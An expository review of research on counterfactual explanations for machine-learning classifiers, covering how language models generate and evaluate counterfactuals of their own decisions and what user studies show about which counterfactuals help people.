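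If the rules agree on every real house, the difference between them has no consequences as long as the world stays the same. But if a developer starts building compact flats with 4 rooms and 80 square metres, a model that uses only the number of rooms will overvalue all of them, and nobody could have learned this from the old data. The tumour classifier described earlier had a similar flaw, because the hospital predicted the diagnosis in its training data. A real scan with the other diagnosis would usually have come from the other hospital as well, so the two scans would have differed in both respects. An edit that alters only the traces of the hospital can show whether the classifier relies on them.

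Even the research that argues for real cases benefits from controlled changes. In the most striking example from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car with failed brakes should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The scenario was invented, and because nothing else had changed, the contradiction is easy to see. (Each model answered each question only once, so one would want to repeat the test to rule out chance.)

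Resetting features one at a time can again produce implausible inputs. Suppose a breast-cancer patient in her sixties, past menopause, has a real neighbour in her thirties who is premenopausal, and the model gives them different outputs. To learn whether age or menopause made the difference, we have to test a woman in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later, or a premenopausal woman in her sixties. The first is the impossible patient that Mayne and colleagues object to. The model's output for her is still a fact about the model, and testing her may be the only way to separate the two features. But the model has never had such a patient as input, so its output may tell us little about how it treats real ones.

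Real data also cover only what has already happened, and they cover common cases best. An attacker who wants to fool a model has no reason to submit typical inputs. Because Mayne and colleagues skipped records with fewer than ten close neighbours, their scores describe ordinary patients and employees better than unusual ones. Similarly, if a loan applicant has an unusual history, the bank may have no record close to hers. The only nearby inputs it can test are then altered versions of her application.

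## Counterfactuals for text, and those that language models write about themselves

Changing the words in a sentence can make it ungrammatical, a problem that doesn't arise when changing the income on a loan application. Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021), in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*, illustrate this with "I loved how the police helped me solve my case", which a classifier rates as positive. Deleting words until the rating turns negative, following Martens and Provost, can produce "how the police helped me solve my". The reader can't tell whether the rating changed because "loved" is missing or because the classifier has rarely seen such broken text.

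Swapping words at random is no better, because most swaps make nonsense. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 600,000 ways to replace one word in a 20-word sentence. Gradient search can't be applied directly to text either, because it changes the input in small steps, such as raising an income from £30,000 to £30,010, and there is no equivalent small step from "loved" to another word.

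There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. If we count changed words, "The food was not good" is closer to "The food was good" than "The meal was excellent" is, because it needs one insertion rather than two replacements. If we compare meanings, "The meal was excellent" should be closer. Researchers often report both the number of edits and the similarity of the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent meaning. But similarity of meaning is an awkward target for a counterfactual, since turning praise into criticism has to change the meaning.

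Robeer and colleagues want edits that readers can notice and that could occur in the kind of text being classified, even if the edits don't make sense as reasons. In their example, the classifier also rates "I loved how the men helped me solve my case" as negative. Because this is an ordinary sentence, it is better evidence of a flaw in the classifier than the fragment is.

### Letting a language model make the edit

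Language models have learned which words go together, so researchers began to use them to edit text, as in two well-known systems from 2021, MiCE and Polyjuice. MiCE, by Ross and colleagues, uses a version of the language model T5 trained further for editing, and it needs access to the classifier's internals. Polyjuice, by Wu and colleagues, uses a version of GPT-2 and takes a code that specifies the kind of edit, but Robeer and colleagues point out that a person has to decide where to apply the changes. Their own method, CounterfactualGAN, needs neither access to the classifier's internals nor a person to choose where to edit. It turns a sentence into an embedding, moves the embedding towards the desired output and turns it back into words, while a second network penalises results that it can distinguish from real text.

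Current methods mostly give a general-purpose language model an instruction. A single request often fails, because the language model has to guess how the classifier will respond. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present iFlip, which lets the language model try again:

1. The language model receives the text, the classifier's label and the label to aim for, and rewrites the text.
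2. The classifier labels the new text. If it gives the desired label, the program stops and returns the text.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives its failed attempt with some feedback and rewrites it. The program then repeats step 2, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its label, a list of the words that most influenced the label according to a method such as SHAP, or a critique that the language model writes of its own attempt. Wang and colleagues tested iFlip on a classifier based on BERT, using film reviews, news articles sorted into four topics, and pairs of sentences. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These are the shares of valid counterfactuals when Llama 3.3 70B did the editing:

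| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Pairs, editing the first sentence | Pairs, editing the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIZLE (one request) | 92% | 42% | 40% | 53% |
| CGG (one request, with influential words marked) | 89% | 53% | 31% | 27% |
| Causal What-Ifs (repeated self-review) | 92% | 64% | 37% | 42% |
| iFlip with written critiques | 99.6% | 90% | 57% | 68% |

Sentence pairs are the hardest because the label depends on the logical relation between the two sentences, and replacing one prominent word may not change that relation. In the table, any change of label counts as a success, although iFlip is meant to produce a particular label.

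Wang and colleagues report that, averaged over all their experiments, iFlip's validity was 79% higher than that of the other methods in relative terms, while similarity to the original text was only 5% lower. iFlip rewrote the text more heavily in some experiments, such as the news experiment in the table, where similarity was 0.53, compared with 0.71 for FIZLE.

The feedback seems to matter less than the chance to try again. With the smallest editor, OLMo2 7B, FIZLE's average validity over the four columns was 40%. The iFlip loop reached 75% without any feedback and 78% with written critiques. Pointing the editor to randomly chosen words gave 80%, so precise explanations of the classifier's behaviour added little here. Stopping at the first success mattered more, because later rewrites sometimes undid a valid counterfactual when Wang and colleagues let the program continue.

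Three people also rated ten news examples and preferred iFlip's counterfactuals to those of FIZLE and CGG. This is weak evidence that iFlip's counterfactuals are useful, since the other methods often failed to change the label.

### When a model explains its own decision

In iFlip, one program edits the text and another labels it. Someone who uses a chatbot is more likely to ask the chatbot what would have changed its answer. Suppose a language model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. When his doctor asks what would need to be different, the model answers that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110. This answer takes very little computation to produce, but it is correct only if the model predicts low risk when given the same patient with a pressure of 110.

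The doctor can test the model's counterfactual by presenting the altered patient in a new conversation. It has to be new because the model's earlier answers could influence the next one, a point Zahra Dehghanighobadi, Asja Fischer and Muhammad Bilal Zafar stressed in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025). Mayne, Kearns and colleagues wrote in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) that such earlier work found that self-written counterfactuals are typically valid, but didn't measure whether they changed the input more than necessary.

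With ordinary text, nobody can measure this exactly, because nobody can search every possible text for the closest valid one. Mayne and colleagues therefore used tables small enough to cover every case:

- For income, the model decides whether a person earns over $50,000 from 80 possible ages and 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 combinations.
- For house prices, it decides whether a house costs over $1.5 million from its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which makes 1,600 combinations.
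- For heart disease, it decides whether a patient has the disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, which makes 1,936 combinations.

They wrote each combination as a short description and asked seven language models for a decision on every one, which gave them each model's complete decision boundary. The decisions didn't have to be right, because the counterfactuals are supposed to explain whatever the model decided.

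After each decision, the researchers asked the model to revise the description so that the model would have given the other answer. In one prompt, they asked only for such a revision. In another, they asked for the smallest revision that would land "just the other side of your internal decision boundary" and explained how to compute Gower distance. Both prompts listed the values each feature could take.

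To measure how far a valid counterfactual overshoots, Mayne and colleagues define its excess distance:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the model's counterfactual, and x* is the closest input for which the model gives the other answer. An excess distance of 0 means that no valid counterfactual is closer. The largest possible Gower distance in these data is 1, so an excess of 0.4 means that x′ is farther from x than necessary by 40% of that maximum.

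Suppose a house has 3,000 square feet, 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors, and the model would call it expensive at 4,000 square feet. Areas in the data run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the closest counterfactual has a distance of (1,000/9,500)/4 = 0.03. If the model instead proposes the largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is about 0.62. OpenAI's o3 proposed exactly this largest house 46% of the time when it was asked to make a house expensive without being told to keep the edits small.

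| Model | Excess, open prompt: income | House prices | Heart disease | Validity, minimal prompt: income | House prices | Heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 50% | 15% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 11% | 13% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10% | 21% | 25% |
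| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 67% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 52% | 19% | 19% |
| o3 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 50% | 40% | 32% |

With the open prompt, all the models except the two DeepSeek ones produced valid counterfactuals more than 99% of the time, and o3 reached 100% on all three data sets. But o3 overshot by 0.16 to 0.50. Proposing a huge house is a safe way to change the answer, but it doesn't show the owner where the threshold lies.

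With the minimal prompt, average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. It fell to about 20% on house prices and about 27% on heart disease. The valid counterfactuals were close to the best possible, with average excess distances of at most 0.07, partly because they came from inputs near the boundary, where a small edit is enough. Even with this prompt, the models found a closest valid counterfactual only 15% of the time on average, compared with 3% for the open prompt.

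### Whether the boundary or the self-knowledge is at fault

A language model can answer differently when a question is reworded. If rewording moved its decision boundary, a counterfactual that failed under one wording might be valid under another. Mayne and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 3.3 70B about the income data with 50 different wordings and a setting that makes its answers more random. Its decisions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. This largely rules out an unstable boundary for that model and data set, but they didn't repeat the test on the other models and data sets.

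The models might also fail because they can't compute the distance. In a separate test, each model had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given house. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were right at least 98% of the time, and o3 never made a mistake. The others scored between 58% and 72%, compared with 25% for guessing. Poor arithmetic may explain some of the weaker models' failures, but it can't explain o3's.

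The result also held for Llama 3.3 70B when Mayne and colleagues reworded the request for a counterfactual in 20 ways, and when they used other distance measures, including the MAD-scaled one. (They describe the check on distances as using house prices, but its Gower figures are identical to those for the income data.)

The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own answers well. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. The model compared distances correctly, but it reasoned about house prices in general and never about how it would itself classify the revised house. When they gave it a six-step plan that included predicting its own answer for at least five candidates, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and average excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. They suggest that ordinary training never rewards a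 model for predicting how it would behave in another conversation.

The study counts a counterfactual that stops one step short of the boundary as invalid, just like one that changes almost nothing, and its measure of excess distance leaves out both. A house owner could still learn roughly where the threshold is from a near miss. The results are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' later finding that models' explanations help to predict their answers about real neighbouring cases, because an explanation can identify the right features without locating the boundary.

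For tables like these, a program could repair the overshoot by querying the model, starting from the largest house and undoing the changes that aren't needed. If only the area still differs, the threshold is at one of 14 possible values between 3,500 and 10,000 square feet. Repeatedly halving that range finds it in at most four more queries, provided the model's prediction never switches back to cheap as the area increases. The model's own counterfactual would then be a useful starting point for a search, but far short of a finished explanation.

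### Larger models and simpler texts

A more recent study gives a more favourable picture of large models. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models from two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled a text, edited it minimally to get the other label, and then labelled the edited text. The texts were film reviews and sentence pairs, with "yes" or "no" as the answer to whether one sentence follows from the other. These are some of the validity rates with the basic prompt:

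| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all the tests, validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The rise was steep among small models and much flatter among large ones. On film reviews, Llama gained only 2 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, which is about three doublings. Some of the early rise may also have little to do with self-knowledge, because if a tiny model labels almost every review positive, even a well-chosen edit won't change the label.

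Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of the changed words people had marked as evidence for the label. If a model changes five words and people had marked three of them, it scores 0.6. Larger models scored higher, but even the largest typically made 40% to 50% of their changes outside the marked words. The score measures how far the edits agree with human reasons, so a model that relied on something people consider irrelevant, such as an actor's name, would score badly if it explained itself accurately.

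The difference matters for one of their prompts, which asked the model to list the words behind its label and then change only those. This prompt gave the highest agreement with human evidence in 15 of 20 comparisons with the other prompts, and the edits closest to the original text in 15. The figures only partly support the claim by Kalyvas and colleagues that it also lowered validity. Compared with the basic prompt, validity fell in 9 of the 20 settings, including all those with Qwen models of 14 billion parameters or more, where it dropped by up to 11 points. It rose in the other 11 settings, and the overall average went from 62% to 63%. A safer conclusion is that edits can look more human without becoming more reliable, and that for the larger Qwen models they became less reliable.

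A third prompt kept the model's original answer in the conversation while the model wrote the edit, and had the highest average validity, at 65%. The basic prompt mentions only what "the classifier" predicted and doesn't tell the model that it was the classifier. The basic prompt therefore tests whether a model can write a review that a classifier would call positive, which is a more general skill than predicting its own behaviour.

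Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relation between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. Differences between the studies could explain this. Their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and at that size the Qwen models were already close to their best. Their seven models also came from different families, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. On the income data with the minimal prompt, Gemma 2 27B produced valid counterfactuals more than three times as often as the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

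The tasks differ even more. Most film reviews contain words that plainly express approval or disapproval, and replacing them moves the review far across the decision boundary. To change the prediction for a house of 3,000 square feet, the model has to identify a number that is large enough.

The studies also measure the size of an edit differently. Kalyvas and colleagues compare the edited text with the original, whereas excess distance compares it with the closest valid alternative. In an example from their prompts, the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Changing "failed to engage" to "engaged" might have been enough. In a long review, rewriting such a sentence would hardly lower the closeness score, even if most of the changes were unnecessary. High validity on film reviews therefore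 resembles what Mayne and colleagues found with their open prompt. Large models can cross the boundary in both studies, but only the tables show how badly they judge where it is.

### Newer models and harder questions

The models in both studies are now old. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models, some much newer, on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. One task is to write an edit that would change the model's answer, and others include predicting whether a given edit would change it. A model scores above zero only if it does better than a simple rule based on its usual behaviour. For example, if edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but scores zero.

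The best average score was 0.147 out of 1, for DeepSeek-V3.1. This average covers all nine tasks, so it doesn't show how well the models write edits in particular. Newer models also made simple mistakes. In one arithmetic problem, adding a short misleading text changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When asked separately, both models said the added text wouldn't change their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was given the task of writing code that finds the largest number in a list. It predicted that an instruction to name some variables "for_", "while_" and "range_" wouldn't make it use a loop, but it then used one in all five attempts.

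Models succeed even less often on medical questions, although the test is less convincing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to make a small, realistic change to the patient's case in an exam question so that a different answer became correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts passed. In one that passed, the model raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one that failed, the model changed a man with an inflamed bowel into a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

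To pass, a change had to be plausible and limited as well as valid. Two of the six models judged plausibility, and no doctors checked their judgements. One of the two, GPT-4o mini, judged 837 of the 900 attempts, including at least 87 of its own. The target was the first answer option that differed from the model's own answer, so some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small change. The best model, MedGemma 27B, passed 63% of the time, which suggests that the task was feasible in many cases but doesn't show how many.

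Some researchers use a separate program to investigate a model instead of asking the model about itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts. An investigating model then tries 5 to 15 edits of the prompt and counts how often the behaviour occurs after each one. In their main example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 descriptions of a piece of code. When the investigator renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of 30. Renaming the parameters doesn't change the calculation, so the counterfactual shows that the original names were causing the mistake. One investigation costs about one or two dollars with an expensive investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one.

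Such experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and more mixed results. Zeng and colleagues improved the average score of three open models in a similar way, by rewarding correct predictions and edits that changed the answer.

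This training doesn't necessarily give a model special access to its own workings. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tests, a trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did. In another pair, each model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour, so the evidence is mixed. If general ability matters more than self-knowledge, it may be better to have a stronger model write the counterfactual for a weak model's decision. The weak model can then be run on the counterfactual to check that its output changes.

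## Which counterfactuals help people

A refused loan applicant may have dozens of valid counterfactuals, and someone has to decide which to show her. Researchers seldom test this choice on people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey which found that only 7% of papers on counterfactual methods compared different methods on users.

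### Real cases against closest ones

Kuhl and colleagues made the most direct comparison between real cases and computed ones. In their game, the player feeds a pack of ten aliens for 12 rounds. Each round, the player chooses up to six leaves of each of five plants, and the pack grows or shrinks. After every second round, the game shows what the player could have fed the aliens in the last two rounds to get a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw natural counterfactuals, which came from the model's training data.

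The aliens multiply faster when they eat more of plant 2, but only if they also eat one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Suppose a player serves only three leaves of plant 2. The closest counterfactual might add one leaf of plant 4. If that meal isn't in the training data, the other group might see one that also adds a leaf of plant 1, which has no effect. This probably happened often, since a random sample the size of the training data would cover only about 28% of the possible meals.

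Kuhl and colleagues expected the real cases to teach players more, by giving them a better picture of the data, but the closest group did better towards the end of the game. Its packs were larger by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and by 1.10 in round 12, though the groups did not differ reliably over the game as a whole. These results exclude 26 of the 100 participants, removed for careless or hasty answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the other.

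The last figure is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The difference in how the two groups progressed over the rounds explained only about 3% of the variation not attributed to other effects. The paper's t values for the last two rounds also seem to be swapped. If so, the difference between the groups in round 12 would remain significant after a correction for testing 12 rounds, but the difference in round 11 would not. Pack size also compounds, because each round multiplies the previous pack by a factor between 0 and 2. A player who finds a good meal early benefits in every later round, so the gap in round 12 partly reflects earlier choices.

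The players' own ratings of how helpful the explanations were showed no such gap, averaging 3.70 in the closest group and 3.64 in the other. When asked which plants mattered, players who had seen real cases classified 3.2 of the five plants correctly on average, compared with 2.9 in the closest group and 2.5 for guessing. Only the players shown real cases did reliably better than guessing on this question. But the two groups did not differ reliably from each other, and both did better than guessing when asked which plants did *not* matter, so this is weak evidence that real cases gave players a clearer idea of the rule.

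Kuhl and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two meanings of plausibility. In computational terms, a counterfactual is plausible if it resembles the data, but people may find one plausible if it resembles what actually happened. On this account, the closest counterfactuals felt more plausible to the players than the real cases did. Kuhl and colleagues also suggest that a near miss motivates people to improve, and that larger differences are harder to take in. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the survey had no question about how plausible the counterfactuals seemed to players.

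Nobody knows beforehand what aliens eat, so players couldn't recognise a meal as typical. The researchers also built the data from all possible combinations of plants, so the amounts of different plants didn't rise and fall together. Players who saw real cases therefore got more distant counterfactuals without the usual benefit of learning which features go together. The study is good evidence that taking a counterfactual from the data isn't enough to make it helpful, but we can't conclude much from it about real loan applications, in which income and credit limit do rise together.

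Evidence from more familiar material is mixed. Delaney and colleagues describe a study by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals for realism, typicality and suitability. A method designed to meet such criteria scored higher than Wachter's on all three. In another study they describe, by Cai and colleagues, 1,150 people drew common objects for a program to identify. When the program got a drawing wrong, seeing other drawings of the intended object improved people's understanding, but seeing similar drawings of other objects, which are close to natural counterfactuals, did not. The similar drawings could come from up to three other classes at once, which may have confused people.

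### A range instead of a single point

A range of valid values, such as "a living area of 90 to 100 square metres", leaves room for small shortfalls and may also help people understand the model. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested such ranges on 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with a model's help. Each participant saw either no explanation, SHAP weights, the closest counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at €50,000 less.

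In the first part, participants saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price. The errors of people who saw ranges were 0.16 standard deviations smaller, on the study's transformed scale, than those of people who saw no explanation, and this difference was statistically significant. For single counterfactuals, the improvement was 0.12 and fell just short of significance. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, and the gap of 0.04 between the two kinds of counterfactual is far too small to support the abstract's claim that the results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges over the other explanations.

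The improvement also may not reflect a better understanding of the model. In the second part, participants predicted the model's output before seeing it, and no group did better than another. In the third, they could let the model estimate the price for them. People who had seen ranges chose the model more often than people without explanations, at least when they could see all the features of the house. The model was usually more accurate than the participants, so the ranges might have improved estimates in the first part just by encouraging people to stay close to its prediction. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so their study can't show whether people would also have followed a bad model.

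### The changes people make themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They gave 42 computer science students 50 images of handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. A student might be told that the network had mistaken a 5 for a 3, and then edit the image to help the network read it correctly. The researchers told half the students to make the smallest possible changes. In a smaller pilot, five people edited 30 doodles of objects such as pizzas and bicycles.

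The researchers compared these edits with those of four programs: Wachter's method, the prototype method, REVISE, and CEM-PN, which looks for small changes but uses an autoencoder to keep them realistic. On the digits, people changed the images much more than every program except REVISE. The students trying to make the smallest changes made smaller ones than the others, but their edits were still larger than the programs' edits. People drew rotor blades on a doodle of a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom. Three of the programs made barely visible changes to the doodle, and REVISE found no counterfactual.

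| Who made the edit | Network's confidence, digits | Network's confidence, doodles | Fit with local density of the data, digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter's method | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

The confidence columns give the network's average probability for the intended class when random parts of the network are switched off. People's edits scored by far the highest on this measure, and in another test they were also the most similar to typical members of the intended class. REVISE came first in the last column, where higher is better, although the network was least confident about its images. Both measures are supposed to show how representative a counterfactual is, so which method looks best can depend on the measure used.

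Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical cases to ones near the decision boundary. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the students made counterfactuals and nobody tested whether seeing one helps people understand the network. Every image also already belonged to the class it was supposed to reach, so the natural edit was to finish or tidy the drawing, whereas a refused loan application has no correct version to restore.

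The editing tool also doesn't seem to have let the students run the network on their edits. Someone who can't see where the boundary is has a good reason to go well past it, as o3 did when it proposed the largest possible house. The researchers also averaged all the responses to each image before comparing them with the programs' output. An average of 42 drawings of a 5 will tend to look more like a typical 5 than most of the individual drawings do, so the averaging may have increased the measured similarity to typical cases. The finding that people make large, recognisable changes doesn't depend on the averaging.

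### Choosing between two ways to get a loan

People who want advice have different needs from people trying to understand a model. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan, and to choose between two sets of changes that would get it approved. The applications were artificial and had five features: income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested.

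In a pilot with 20 people and 20 pairs of options, participants chose the closer option about 64% of the time and the one with fewer changes about 69% of the time. Both measures predicted choices better than chance, though Choudhury and colleagues take these figures as evidence against them. The researchers tried to improve on both measures with a distance that weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change, but participants chose the option closer by this distance only 36% of the time. Because the researchers selected only pairs on which the two distances disagreed, the percentages don't show how often people prefer closer counterfactuals in general.

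The participants explained that they disagreed with the weights, and also with each other. One found education among the easiest features to change, after the loan amount and income, while another ranked it as the hardest. The main study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. Of 43 people who signed up, 41 completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between options in 25 scenarios, and the researchers used the choices to fit a Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each feature i a strength β_i, such that the probability of someone preferring to change feature i rather than feature j is

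e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

The weight of a feature is −β_i, so features that a person is reluctant to change get high weights.

In the second interview, each participant saw 15 new pairs in which one option was closer by ordinary distance and the other by the participant's own weights. On average, participants chose the option closer by their own weights 80% of the time, and only two of the 41 chose it less than half the time. This is the study's strongest result because the weights came from one set of choices and predicted another.

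In the earlier loan example, the applicant can either earn 7.5 thousand more, or pay off one debt and earn 1.25 thousand more. The first option is closer by MAD-scaled distance, at 0.75 compared with 1.125. If she finds raising her income hard and gives income a weight of 2 and debts a weight of 0.5, the distances become 1.5 and 0.75, and the second option is closer.

However, her choices don't determine where zero is on the scale of weights, so someone has to decide, and this decision can change the ranking. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the differences between strengths, so adding 3 to both of her weights would fit her choices equally well. But it would change the distances to 3.75 and 4.125, making the first option closer again.

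Nine further scenarios tested whether people limit how large a change they will accept. Once a participant had chosen an option, the interviewer gradually made its change larger, for example by raising the required income from $5,500 to $6,000 and then to $6,500, until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant would not accept a target credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. The last ten scenarios compared exact amounts with rounded ones, such as $5,257.29 and $5,500, and participants chose each about half the time.

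Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a two-stage model. It first discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then predicts that she will choose the closest remaining option, with distance measured using her own weights. If our applicant can't earn more than 5 thousand extra, the model discards the first option whatever her weights are.

Choudhury and colleagues report that the model predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84%. With so few choices, the true figure could plausibly be between about 68% and 93%. They counted only the 32 of 369 scenarios in which both options were acceptable, so the result tests the weights but not the limits. It also comes from the same data that suggested the model, which they acknowledge may make it too favourable.

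The study didn't include real cases or vary how realistic the options were, and the researchers sampled each applicant's features independently of one another. Participants were also choosing for imaginary applicants, so it remains unknown whether they would make the same choices with their own money, or act on them. Still, the results explain why a single distance measure for all applicants is a poor guide to advice.

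### Whether scores predict ratings

If computed scores captured what people value, researchers could use them in place of user studies. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, show what such scores would need to capture. They analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 196 people, after excluding ten others. Each person rated their overall satisfaction and seven specific qualities. Together, the seven ratings explained about 72% of the variation in satisfaction with counterfactuals that had not been used to fit the statistical model.

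Feasibility and trust (the belief that the changes would bring about the desired outcome) mattered most for satisfaction. A rating one point higher on either went with about 0.36 points more satisfaction, with the other ratings held constant. The importance of feasibility fits the limits that Choudhury and colleagues found. But the same people gave all the ratings, so someone who disliked a counterfactual may have rated it lower on everything, which would make satisfaction look more predictable than it is.

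Domnich and colleagues also report that complexity was largely independent of satisfaction, and conclude that more detail needn't reduce satisfaction. The weak correlation doesn't support that conclusion. Their complexity scale ran from −2 for "too simple" to +2 for "too complex", with the ideal at 0, and satisfaction was highest near the middle. When satisfaction falls off on both sides of the ideal, the correlation can be close to zero even if complexity matters a great deal.

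Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested scores that a computer can calculate. They used the prototype method to generate counterfactuals from data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. For 85 of these, they calculated seven scores, including sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data. Then 167 people rated the counterfactuals on qualities such as plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and each counterfactual received about 24 ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings into one measure of quality.

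Across all 85 counterfactuals, six of the seven scores had almost no correlation with this measure. The exception was the trust score, which compares a counterfactual's distance from training cases of its new class with its distance from cases of other classes, and doesn't measure people's trust. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality.

The results also differed between data sets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity and two other scores correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, the trust score and a measure of how many important features had changed correlated positively with ratings (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity.

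These interpretations depend on how the researchers coded the answers. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the correlations use this scale, a negative correlation with the number of changed features means that people preferred more changes, and higher trust scores go with worse ratings. The average for understandability was 1.87, which looks more like a good rating on the original scale than a bad one on a reversed scale. The correlations would be equally strong either way, so the main finding stands, but the direction of the preferences is uncertain.

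Combining scores didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of statistical model, and most of the resulting models predicted new ratings less accurately than guessing the average. The best combination for predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the example they describe in most detail, explained 33% of the variation. Luck may account for much of that, since it was the best of 127 combinations on only 25 counterfactuals.

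With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.5, so it could easily have missed weaker ones. All the counterfactuals also came from one method, so they may have been too similar for the scores to distinguish them well. Individual raters agreed little about which counterfactuals were good, so no single score could match them all. Participants in the credit study also disagreed about which features were easy to change.

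### Ranking methods by score alone

Many papers nevertheless claim that a new method is better because it scores higher on proximity, sparsity or plausibility. A developer can use these scores to see how much closeness to the original each version of NICE trades for realism, but not to decide which version a customer should see.

If plausibility is measured by distance to the nearest training case, the real cases in the alien game would have scored perfectly, but choosing by proximity would have picked the more helpful explanations. In the credit study, when proximity conflicted with people's own weights, proximity was usually the worse guide.

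A bank giving advice could ask the applicant for her limits before it searches. Choudhury and colleagues point out that the bank then doesn't need to estimate them. The bank could then offer her several options within those limits and let her choose, instead of fixing the weights in advance.

Researchers who want to help people understand a model need to test what people learn, because satisfaction is a poor measure of learning. The players who learned more from the alien game didn't rate its explanations more highly. In *Features of Explainability*, counterfactuals improved people's predictions, but people found them only slightly more satisfying than plain descriptions.

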